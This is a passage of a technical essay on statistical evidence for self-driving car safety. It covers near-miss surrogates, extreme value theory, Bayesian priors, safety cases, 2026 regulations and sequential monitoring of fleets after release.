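In Appendix C of *Simulating the Unseen*, Li and colleagues propose adding near-misses to the data. A model looks at the moments before each time step and estimates how likely a crash is. If the estimate is above a threshold $\tau$ and no crash follows, the step is a near-miss. Such steps make up a share $\alpha$ of all steps, which is far larger than the crash probability $p$. Li and colleagues count crashes and near-misses together, so that the relative error over $N$ steps falls:

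$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(p+\alpha)}}$$

They present the second expression as the error in estimating $p$, but it is the error in estimating $p+\alpha$, the combined rate of crashes and near-misses. Suppose a record contains 4 crashes and 4,000 near-misses. The combined count of 4,004 has a relative error of 1.6%. To get the crash rate from it, we have to multiply the combined rate by the crash share $s=p/(p+\alpha)$, the fraction of these events that are crashes. If we estimate $s$ from the same record, its relative variance is $(1-s)/(Np)$. For rare events, the two relative variances add up to

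$$\frac{1}{N(p+\alpha)}+\frac{1-s}{Np}=\frac{s}{Np}+\frac{1-s}{Np}=\frac{1}{Np}$$

This is exactly the relative variance we get from crashes alone. In the example, the error in the combined rate is 1.6% and the error in the crash share is just under 50%, which combine to give 50%. So when $\alpha$ is unknown, the Cramér–Rao bound on $p$ is the same however many near-misses we count.

The mistake is easier to see if we lower $\tau$ to zero. Every step without a crash then counts as a near-miss, so $p+\alpha$ equals 1. The formula gives a relative error of $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.003% for a billion steps, even if the record contains no crashes.

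In the paper's main text, which is more cautious than its appendix, Li and colleagues write that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but "unreliable for quantifying absolute risk".

### How well do we need to know the crash share?

Near-misses do help if we know the crash share from somewhere else. For the record with 4 crashes and 4,000 near-misses, the error of the crash rate estimated from the combined count depends almost entirely on how well we know it:

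| Error in the crash share | Error in the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 50% (estimated from the same record) | 50% |
| 40% (from another source) | 40% |
| 10% (from another source) | 10% |
| None | 1.6% |

A precision-weighted average of the estimate with a 40% error and the estimate from the four crashes in the record reduces the error to 31%. Ten times as many near-misses would barely change the middle rows.

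The other source usually has to include crashes too. Measuring the crash share to within 40% takes about six crashes, and measuring it to within 10% takes about 100. Near-misses let us use crashes from another record, such as that of an older version of the software or a fleet of human drivers, but we must assume that the crash share is the same in both records.

Betschinske and colleagues describe this problem for automatic emergency braking. Such a system brakes for no reason when it predicts a collision that isn't going to happen. False predictions are more common than false braking, so engineers can measure their rate sooner, then multiply it by the chance that a false prediction leads to braking to estimate how often false braking occurs. To reduce the amount of test driving, they can take that chance from an older system's recordings. But if the new system makes different kinds of false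 prediction, the estimate may be biased.

A large fleet could measure its own crash share. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be enough to estimate how many near-misses its cars have per injury crash, with an error of about 7%. If the answer were 1,000, the cars would have about 390 near-misses a day, and a software update that doubled that number would stand out within a day. Detecting a doubling from injury crashes takes three to four weeks. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) tested a monitor of this kind in simulation and found that it stopped unsafe software much sooner than counting failures did. Such a monitor would work less well if an update left the number of near-misses unchanged but made each one twice as likely to end in a crash.

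### Averaging crash probabilities instead

Appendix C already assumes a model that estimates the crash probability of each scene. If we trust that model, we can use it better than by counting scenes above a threshold, which treats a 2% risk and a 90% risk alike. Let $q$ be the true crash probability of a scene, given what the sensors recorded. The average of $q$ over all scenes is $p$, so the average over $N$ independent scenes is an unbiased estimate of $p$. Its variance is

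$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{N}\le\frac{E[q^2]}{N}\le\frac{p\,q_{\max}}{N}$$

where $q_{\max}$ is the largest crash probability of any scene. The last step works because $q^2$ is never more than $q_{\max}\,q$. Counting crashes has a variance of about $p/N$, so averaging multiplies the relative error by $\sqrt{q_{\max}}$ or less. If no scene has a crash probability above 1%, four expected crashes give an error of at most 5% instead of 50%. The crash count depends on luck in each dangerous scene, and the average leaves that luck out.

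The gain depends on when we assess the scene. A tenth of a second before impact, $q$ may be close to 1, and the formula gives almost no improvement over counting crashes. Several seconds earlier, $q$ is small and the gain is larger, but the model has to predict how everyone will react. Åsljung tried to model collision probabilities and found that this needed a lot of data on how other road users behave in critical moments, which is hard to get. As with the weights in importance sampling, any bias in the model carries over in full to the estimated crash rate.

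### Do hidden causes make the estimate worse?

Crash data often leave out causes such as the weather and the driver's attention. In Appendix B, Li and colleagues argue that averaging over these hidden factors smooths out differences in risk, which lowers the Fisher information and limits how precisely even a large dataset can estimate $p$.

Recording the weather along with crashes would barely reduce the error in an estimate of the average crash probability, even if crashes were ten times as likely in rain. As we saw earlier, a crash count over independent steps varies no more when the risk changes from step to step than when every step has the average risk.

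Hidden factors even reduce the variance when we average a trusted model's crash probabilities. A model that included every cause would assign each scene a probability of 0 or 1, and averaging those probabilities would be the same as counting crashes. When a model includes fewer causes, its probabilities are closer together, so their average varies less from one record to the next.

Hidden factors make it harder to predict which scenes will end in a crash, and they make it risky to apply a crash share from one group of drivers to another. Suppose that in half of all near-misses the driver is attentive and crashes 1 time in 10,000, while in the other half the driver is distracted and crashes 19 times in 10,000. The average is 10 in 10,000. If we applied this average to a system that always behaved like an attentive driver, we would overestimate its crashes tenfold.

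### How close was the near-miss?

Surrogate safety measures describe how close an encounter came to a crash. Time to collision is a common one, but it can be the same in situations that are not equally dangerous. Suppose a car will hit a stationary obstacle in two seconds at its current speed. To stop in time, it has to slow down at a rate equal to its speed divided by twice the time to collision. At 5 metres per second (11 mph), that is a gentle 1.25 m/s². At 30 metres per second (67 mph), it is 7.5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

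The brake threat number avoids this problem by dividing the braking a car needs by the hardest braking it can do. At a value of 1, the car can only just avoid a collision by braking. If we take the maximum as 9.82 m/s², the two cars score 0.13 and 0.76.

With such a scale we can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest sea level in a century from ten years of measurements. We take the highest brake threat number from each encounter and keep those above a threshold $u$. If $u$ is high enough, the chance that a value above $u$ also exceeds some higher level $x$ is approximately

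$$P(X>x\mid X>u)=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

We fit the scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$ to the data. Setting $x=1$ then gives the share of these encounters that we expect to end in a collision, so we can estimate a crash rate from a record without crashes.

In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017), Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson tested whether near-misses can stand in for rear-end collisions. They used about 250,000 km of driving by professional test drivers, mostly in Germany and Sweden. A threshold of 0.17 gave them 5,429 encounters. From these they estimated one collision per 3 million km, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 8.4 million km. They would have needed 59 times as much driving to get a similar interval by counting collisions.

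The estimate involves a long extrapolation. At one collision per 3 million km, only about one in 65,000 of the encounters above the threshold would end in a collision. The result is therefore very sensitive to the shape parameter $\xi$, estimated at 0.10. If $\xi$ were zero and the scale stayed the same, the estimated collision rate would be roughly 10,000 times lower.

They compared their estimate with German crash statistics, from which they calculated one rear-end collision per 3.85 million km. That distance appears to be twice what it should be. They divided 740 billion km of driving by half the number of rear-end collisions, because only one of the two cars causes each collision. But the 740 billion km already include both cars' driving, so they should have divided by the full number of collisions, which gives about 1.9 million km. The interval above still contains this corrected figure.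 Another of their thresholds, 0.34, gave a lower limit of 3.74 million km, which contradicts the corrected figure unless the test drivers were much safer than average. They may have been, since they were trained and rested.

The choice of measure matters even more. When Åsljung and Fredriksson used time to collision on the same data, the fitted curve ended before it reached a crash, which implied that these drivers would never have a rear-end collision. Its most extreme values came mostly from slow traffic. They also reviewed earlier tests of extreme value theory, with mixed results:

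| Type of crash | Measure | Estimate compared with actual crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, test drivers | Brake threat number | One per 3 million km, compared with one per 1.9 million |
| Rear-end, test drivers | Time to collision | No crashes ever |
| Rear-end, 100-Car Study | Time to collision | 175 times too low |
| Leaving the road, one stretch | Time to reach the road edge | 12 a year, compared with 1.8 |
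| Head-on while overtaking, driving simulator | Time to collision | Close |

Time to collision probably worked for overtaking because the driver has a fixed time to get back into lane. In the 100-Car Study, which recorded the everyday driving of ordinary people, almost all the rear-end collisions happened in slow traffic and the near-collisions in free-flowing traffic. The near-collisions were therefore a poor guide to the crashes. Only 29 of the near-collisions had usable radar data.

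Extreme value theory is still one of the more promising ways to reduce the test miles needed, and Betschinske and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues have since applied it to the brake threat number in field data from Volvo cars (*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, 2026). But a developer should choose the measure and threshold before seeing the results, as with human benchmarks, and check both against real crashes.

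### Do roads with more near-misses have more crashes?

In the 1980s, American road engineers already had official guidelines for counting near-misses by eye. Phones and cars can now count them automatically. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. Stretches with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile, even after the researchers accounted for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps.

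The link was statistically significant in both states, but it was weak and much weaker in California than in Virginia. The regression coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Among otherwise similar roads, those with half as much hard braking therefore had 15% fewer crashes in Virginia and 1.4% fewer in California. If the ratio of crashes to hard braking were fixed, they would have had 50% fewer in both states. Random variation in the braking data, which came from a single month, probably explains part of the shortfall, since it pulls such coefficients towards zero.

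The study is useful for finding dangerous roads. One merge between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways. But the crashes happened before the braking data was collected, so the study doesn't test whether braking predicts later crashes. It also compares roads, and a safety claim requires comparing drivers. A developer could halve its cars' hard braking by programming them to brake more gently, without preventing any crashes.

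### From a minor crash to a serious injury

Once a crash has happened, physics makes it easier to estimate how badly someone could be hurt. The usual measure of severity is $\Delta v$, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), $\Delta v$ is about half the impact speed when a car hits another car of the same mass, and close to the full impact speed when it hits a truck or bus.

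Researchers then use curves fitted to past crashes to convert $\Delta v$ into the probability of an injury of a given severity:

$$g(\Delta v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,\Delta v)}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the severity and on the direction of impact. When one car runs into the back of another, either car's occupants can be hurt. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines the two curves by treating the injuries as independent once the speeds are known. If the probabilities are 2% and 3%, the chance of at least one injury is $1-0.98\times0.97$, or 4.9%.

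This is the same method as averaging the crash probabilities of scenes. Suppose a fleet has had 100 minor crashes, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries is only 0.5, so counting serious injuries would estimate it with a relative error of 141%. Adding up the probabilities gives an error of about 10%, because the error then depends on the number of minor crashes, and there were 100 of them.

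The curves also have errors. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) reports that above 85 km/h, one published curve for any injury in a rear-end collision is inconsistent with the curves for more severe injuries. The severity classes in *STEAM & MoSAFE* are for belted front-row occupants, but robotaxi passengers often sit in the back, and pedestrians need separate curves.

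### Does a human link apply to a driverless car?

In Waymo's human benchmarks, 5.7% of injury crashes are serious (58 of 1,024). If the same share applied to Waymo, about ten of its 183 injury crashes would have been serious, and the chance of three or fewer would have been less than 1%. Three were serious. The human share therefore seems to overestimate Waymo's serious crashes about threefold, although this factor is very uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. The result would also be weaker if Waymo reclassified some of its pending cases as serious.

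A difference like this is plausible because driverless cars have different kinds of crashes from human drivers. In the rear-end crashes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that met its severity threshold, the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, 65% of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. Crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path were less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes.

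Empty seats also affect how often a crash injures someone. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When the study counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Applying the human drivers' percentage to a driverless fleet that often drives empty would therefore overestimate injuries, though the overestimate would shrink as more of the cars carried passengers.

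The link between near-misses and crashes is harder to check, and most tests of it have used human drivers. *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), the final report of the project behind the 250,000 km study, names data from automated cars as the next step. Such data now exist. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues applied extreme value theory to sensor recordings from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads. To validate near-misses as evidence about a driverless fleet, researchers would also have to compare the fleet's own near-misses with its later crashes.

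There are reasons to expect the crash share to differ. In the test drivers' data, the crash rate estimated from moderately dangerous encounters was higher than the rate estimated from the most dangerous ones, perhaps because people react strongly once they notice real danger. Åsljung and Fredriksson expect a smaller difference in automated cars, which don't get distracted and can respond earlier. A car that reacts faster may also be able to safely follow other cars more closely. It would then have more near-misses by a human standard, but not necessarily more crashes.

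The most worrying failures cause crashes without causing near-misses first. Åsljung and Fredriksson say their method can detect small safety margins and late detection of objects, but probably not a driver's heart attack or the failure of a computer that has a backup. Suppose a fleet's near-misses correctly predict one serious crash per 10 million miles, but a rare sensor fault causes five more over the same distance with no warning. The true rate is then six times the estimate, and collecting more near-miss data will not correct it. To show that such faults cause serious crashes at less than a tenth of the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 140 million miles without such a crash.

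## What can justify releasing a vehicle before its miles prove it safe?

A developer can argue for release using its knowledge of the design, test results, and a plan to stop the cars if they crash too often. These give less certainty than several hundred million driverless miles would, but regulators do not require that much certainty. The main rules they adopted or drafted in 2026 rely on a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and on monitoring after release. California also requires at least 50,000 driverless test miles, but showing that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take 5,500 times as many.

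### How many miles is prior knowledge worth?

Bayesian statistics treats the unknown crash rate $r$ as a random quantity. A prior distribution describes what we believe about it before the test, and the test results turn this into a posterior distribution. For crash counts, a convenient prior is the Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$r^{a-1}e^{-br}$$

The probability of $k$ crashes in $n$ miles is proportional to $r^k e^{-rn}$. Multiplying this by the Gamma prior gives another Gamma distribution, with $a+k$ in place of $a$ and $b+n$ in place of $b$.

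If $a=1$ and $b=0$, every crash rate is equally plausible beforehand. Raising $b$ has exactly the same effect as driving $b$ miles without a crash. After $n$ more crash-free miles, the probability that the true rate is above some limit $r_0$ is $e^{-(b+n)r_0}$. To bring this down to 5%, we need

$$n=\frac{3}{r_0}-b$$

Without prior knowledge, this is the rule of three, which gave 275 million miles for deaths in the 2016 RAND study. Prior knowledge worth 100 million death-free miles cuts the test to 175 million miles, and knowledge worth 275 million makes the test unnecessary. Developers have to justify their choice of $b$, because a large enough value would let them "pass" without driving.

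The most obvious source is an earlier version of the software. Suppose it drove 200 million miles without a death. If we were sure that the new version was at least as safe, we could set $b$ to 200 million. If we instead count each old mile as half a new one, $b$ is 100 million. The discount matters as much as the mileage, and we cannot determine it from crash counts alone. We would also need to discount simulated miles.

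### A Cramér–Rao bound with prior information

The Cramér–Rao bound covers only unbiased estimators that use no information beyond the data. The van Trees inequality extends it to biased estimators and to estimators that use prior knowledge.

We again use $\theta=\ln r$, so that errors are relative. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the prior density, $T$ any estimator of $\theta$, and $S$ the score of the data. The proof works as before, except that we now differentiate the joint density of data and parameter. Its score is $S+\pi'/\pi$. If the prior density falls to zero at both ends, integration by parts gives

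$$E\left[(T-\theta)\left(S+\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\right)\right]=1$$

The averages now run over the prior as well as the data. The score $S$ averages zero for every $\theta$, so the cross term disappears when we square the bracket. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$E[(T-\theta)^2]\ge\frac{1}{E[I_N(\theta)]+J},\qquad J=E\left[\left(\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\right)^2\right]$$

The information from the data and the information from the prior simply add up. On this scale, the data's information is the expected crash count $\lambda$, averaged over the prior. For a Gamma prior, $\pi'/\pi$ equals $a-br$, whose variance is $a$, so $J=a$. When the error is small, the relative error is therefore at least about

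$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda+a}}$$

A prior with a relative uncertainty of 50% has $a=4$ and carries as much information as data with four expected crashes. Adding data with 12 expected crashes lowers the limit to 25%, compared with 29% for the data alone.

Because $b$ does not appear in $J$, a prior equivalent to 100 million death-free miles, with $a=1$, adds only as much precision as one expected death. Such a prior can shorten a test of whether the cars are safer than human drivers, but barely helps measure how much safer they are.

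The inequality describes the average error over the crash rates that are plausible under the prior. If an overconfident developer chooses a prior that almost rules out the true rate, the actual error of the developer's estimate can be much larger than that average.

### Why strong prior beliefs are hard to justify

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines whether prior knowledge could make up for limited test evidence on aircraft computers. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

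They start with an observer who has no prior knowledge ($a=1$, $b=0$). After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so the system has a 50:50 chance of running for another $t_0$ hours before it fails. For the median time to failure to be a billion more hours, the observer must already have seen a billion hours without a failure.

With prior knowledge and $a=1$, the median becomes $b+t_0$. If we want a median of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 ($t_0$), the prior has to supply the other 999,000 ($b$). Littlewood and Strigini note that we essentially have to start with the belief we wanted to establish.

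They then go through the places where such a belief could come from:

- **A development method that has always worked.** After $n$ successes in $n$ projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.
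- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can contain mistakes. Even a correct one applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters.
- **Fixing faults as they appear.** In one control system, raising the estimated mean time to failure 3.7-fold took 11.7 times as much total testing, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

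Combining these sources helps, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that it would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They saw two alternatives. Regulators can admit that nobody can confirm the number and certify the system on other grounds, as aviation authorities did, or engineers can design the wider system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants took the second approach by never accepting a claimed failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

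Their argument is less discouraging for cars. Human drivers' rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.6 million hours at 25 miles an hour, so showing that self-driving cars match it takes about 275 times fewer hours than showing that an aircraft meets its requirement. A large fleet can collect that evidence within a few years, but only after the cars are released.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic message but denied having set fixed numerical limits. They said the level of dependability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, they wrote, society can accept a weaker requirement at first, but it should treat this as a decision about acceptable risk instead of claiming more than the evidence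 supports.

### Using only the beliefs we can defend

A Gamma prior assigns a probability to every possible crash rate. A developer may have good grounds for one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the cars meet our target", but not for the whole distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. They specify only the beliefs the developer can defend, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and use the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

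Let $\epsilon$ be the developer's target death rate, $\theta$ now the prior probability that the cars meet it, and $p$ the higher rate we want to rule out. If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior puts all its weight on two rates. With probability $\theta$ the cars only just meet the target, and with probability $1-\theta$ their rate is just above $p$, where they are hardest to tell apart from acceptable cars. After $n$ death-free miles, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is

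$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For a confidence of $c$, we can solve this for the distance:

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to RAND's human death rate and $\epsilon$ to a hundredth of it. The first and third rows of this table are their results, and the other two follow from the same formula:

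| Belief before the test | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% sure they are 100 times safer | 476 million |
| 49% sure they are 100 times safer | 275 million |
| 90% sure they are 100 times safer | 69 million |
| 90% sure they are twice as safe | 137 million |

The method needs fewer miles than RAND's only if the developer is already about 50% sure that its cars are 100 times safer. That is a bold belief, since Waymo's record suggests a fivefold or sixfold reduction in injury crashes. The assumptions in the table's last row are easier to defend and still halve RAND's distance. But that reduction comes almost entirely from the developer's being 90% confident before testing, and a developer who was 95% confident would need no test.

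By the same method, a single death raises the requirement for a developer that is 90% sure of the hundredfold target from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion. For the stricter claim of a rate 62% below the human one, Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.88 billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior that gives all rates equal weight.

These numbers are so high because the paper sets the minimum possible death rate at just one per quadrillion miles. The minimum isn't zero because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. After a death, the worst prior puts good cars at that minimum, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the cars being good. Raising the minimum to one per trillion miles would reduce the 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion, so anyone using the method has to defend the minimum as carefully as the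 90%.

The method can also handle a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million death-free miles, just enough for the claim. If we are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If we are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if we are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because we started out 90% sure that the old version was safe, but are only 80% sure that the new one is no worse. The method therefore requires more miles when we are less sure of an update, whereas pooling the miles of all versions does not account for that doubt.

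### Safety cases

A safety case can supply the prior belief that the Bayesian methods need. It is an argument that begins with a claim, such as "this software is acceptably safe for driverless rides on San Francisco's surface streets". Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely if a computer fails. They support each smaller claim with tests, analysis or past driving.

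*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's safety case. The goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is a judgement about what risk is acceptable. Before a software release, reviewers examine evidence such as simulated collision rates, tests of how the car avoids collisions, and its behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's 2025 paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, sets out criteria for approving each release. The safety case can therefore support releasing a new version before crash statistics can show whether it is safe. Once the software is on the road, Waymo checks its predictions against crashes and other events, and the statistics later show whether the process worked.

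The obvious objection is that the developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and profits from approval. Much of the case also rests on judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. They propose giving each important assumption its own probability. If a case depends on five assumptions and each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. Unless something else supports the claim, the case then justifies no more than 90% confidence, however good the test results are.

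Zhao and colleagues add in their 2025 paper on scenario testing that a vehicle can pass every planned scenario without its developer knowing how much risk remains. A safety case that cites only the number of scenarios passed therefore leaves out the remaining risk, which is the most important quantity.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that judgement is unavoidable. Even a test based only on mileage requires someone to choose the human benchmark and decide whether miles driven on old software count. Writing the argument down at least lets outsiders challenge it. But a safety case that only its author has read deserves little more trust than the author's word, so this reply is convincing only if outsiders can see the evidence and have the power to refuse the vehicle's release.

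### What the rules require

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a developer must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one before it can apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. A company with a permit generally has to drive another 25,000 miles, with or without a safety driver, to expand the conditions in which its cars may operate (California DMV, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*).

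These distances are far too short to support a statistical safety claim. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, we would expect 0.19 injury crashes over the 50,000 driverless miles. A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 15% chance of completing those miles without one. By the rule of three, having no injury crashes shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human benchmark. The mileage clause also does not set a maximum number of crashes.

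The miles still help find common faults. A problem that arises on average once every 10,000 miles has a 99% chance of appearing in 50,000. The minimum makes sense as a check that a developer has a working system, and the state doesn't rely on it alone. California is the only state with a fixed number of test miles, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

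The application must also describe a safety case covering functional safety, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The department may consult outside experts, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that developers need only describe how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be too technical and too long. Asking only for a description is understandable for a licensing office, but it weakens the best reply to the objection that developers write their own safety arguments.

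The state also stopped collecting reports of every disengagement, in which the automated system is switched off, because many were routine or precautionary. It now collects reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, crashes and mileage. Zhao and colleagues had argued against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, so this is an improvement. Publishing mileage alongside crashes would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

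US federal regulators act mainly after a vehicle is released. Carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal equipment standards, which include no test of how well the software drives. NHTSA collects crash reports and can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect. In May 2026 Congress was considering the SELF-DRIVE Act. According to Sidley, the act would stop states from restricting automated driving systems whose developers have a safety case.

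The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, who are better than average because they are neither drunk nor distracted. In June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten principles for applying this standard, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. The consultation on them closed in September, and ministers plan to put them before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

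The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected the idea because British deployments would be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and because the results would arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. This reasoning is right about deaths but may be too pessimistic about injuries. At Waymo's US benchmark, a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes could probably show an improvement within about 1.7 million miles, though the distance may be longer on British roads.

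Instead, the department assumes that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers in tests will also be as safe as such drivers overall. This assumption needs checking, because software can pass behavioural tests and still have a rare, deadly fault. The annual report that the Act requires on how the cars perform would be a good place to check it.

The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted two sets of global rules on 24 June 2026. One is a type-approval regulation, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The other is a technical regulation that other countries, such as the United States, can apply through their own rulemaking. Both require a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring after release. Developers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The rules set no single performance threshold,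 according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft. The type-approval regulation calls for vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the UK government expects it to come into force in early 2027.

The EU's 2022 regulation for approving fully automated vehicles suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and by the rule of three, confirming it would take 750 million death-free miles. A developer can design to this target and argue that its car meets it, but can't drive enough miles before release to demonstrate it.

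| | Before release | Human comparison | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, 50,000 without; description of a safety case | No fixed statistical test | Crash, mileage and failure reports; permit restrictions |
| US federal | Carmaker certifies equipment standards | None for driving software | Crash reports; recalls |
| UK (principles in draft) | Authorisation based on driving behaviour | Careful and competent driver | Annual report on the fleet |
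| UN rules | Safety case, safety management system, three kinds of testing | Competent and careful driver | Monitoring and reporting |

### Watching a fleet after release

Most of these rules rely on monitoring, which requires deciding how many crashes are too many. Testing every month whether the fleet's crash rate is significantly above the human rate would cause too many false alarms. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this effect for medical trials. If a test has a 5% risk of a false positive when the data are checked once, the risk rises to 14% with five equally spaced checks and 25% with twenty.

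A sequential test avoids the problem by using a stricter threshold. Suppose we want to stop a fleet that is twice as dangerous as human drivers. Let $k$ be its crashes so far and $E$ the number we would expect from human drivers over the same distance. We compare how well the two rates explain the record:

$$\Lambda=\frac{(2E)^k e^{-2E}}{E^k e^{-E}}=2^k e^{-E}$$

If the fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers, $\Lambda$ averages 1 at every distance. Because $\Lambda$ can't be negative, the chance that it is 20 or more at any given distance is at most 5%. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is also at most 5%, even if we check after every mile. For a safer fleet, the chance is lower still.

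This gives a simple rule. We stop the fleet at its fifth crash if human drivers would have had fewer than 0.47, at its tenth if they would have had fewer than 3.9, and at its twentieth if they would have had fewer than 10.9. We can design similar rules for other danger levels and calculate roughly how long each takes, on average, to stop a fleet that really is that dangerous:

| Fleet's true crash rate | Crashes before the stop | Miles, if we count injury crashes | Miles, serious-injury crashes | Miles, deaths |
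|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the human rate | 4 | 240,000 | 4.2 million | 81 million |
| 2 times | 17 | 2.2 million | 40 million | 760 million |
| 1.2 times | 195 | 43 million | 775 million | 15 billion |

If we counted injury crashes, we would stop a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers after about 17 of them, roughly eight more than human drivers would have had in the same miles. At Waymo's current pace, that would take about four days. If we counted deaths instead, about 17 people would die over almost four years before we stopped the fleet. Counting injury crashes is therefore a much better way to monitor a fleet, though it would miss a fault that made crashes deadlier without making them more common.

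The same method lets a developer check continually whether it has proved its cars safer. If we design the test for an 80% improvement, a fleet with no deaths must drive far enough that human drivers would be expected to have 3.7 deaths, instead of 3.0. With RAND's figures, that is 344 million miles instead of 275 million. Driving 25% more miles seems worthwhile for the freedom to check at any time, since companies will do so anyway.

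Regulators can act before crash statistics show a problem. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving after dangerous behaviour that caused no collisions, and the state's rules allow limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. A sensible plan would combine these powers with a staged release. A new fleet might first drive two or three million miles on a limited set of streets, enough for a good chance of detecting a doubled injury rate, before adding cars and cities. Each stage limits the number of people harmed if the safety case was wrong.

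### Release early or wait?

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by David Groves and Kalra, who also co-wrote RAND's 2016 study, makes the best-known case for early release. It compares allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of its hundreds of scenarios for how quickly the cars spread and improve, early release saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

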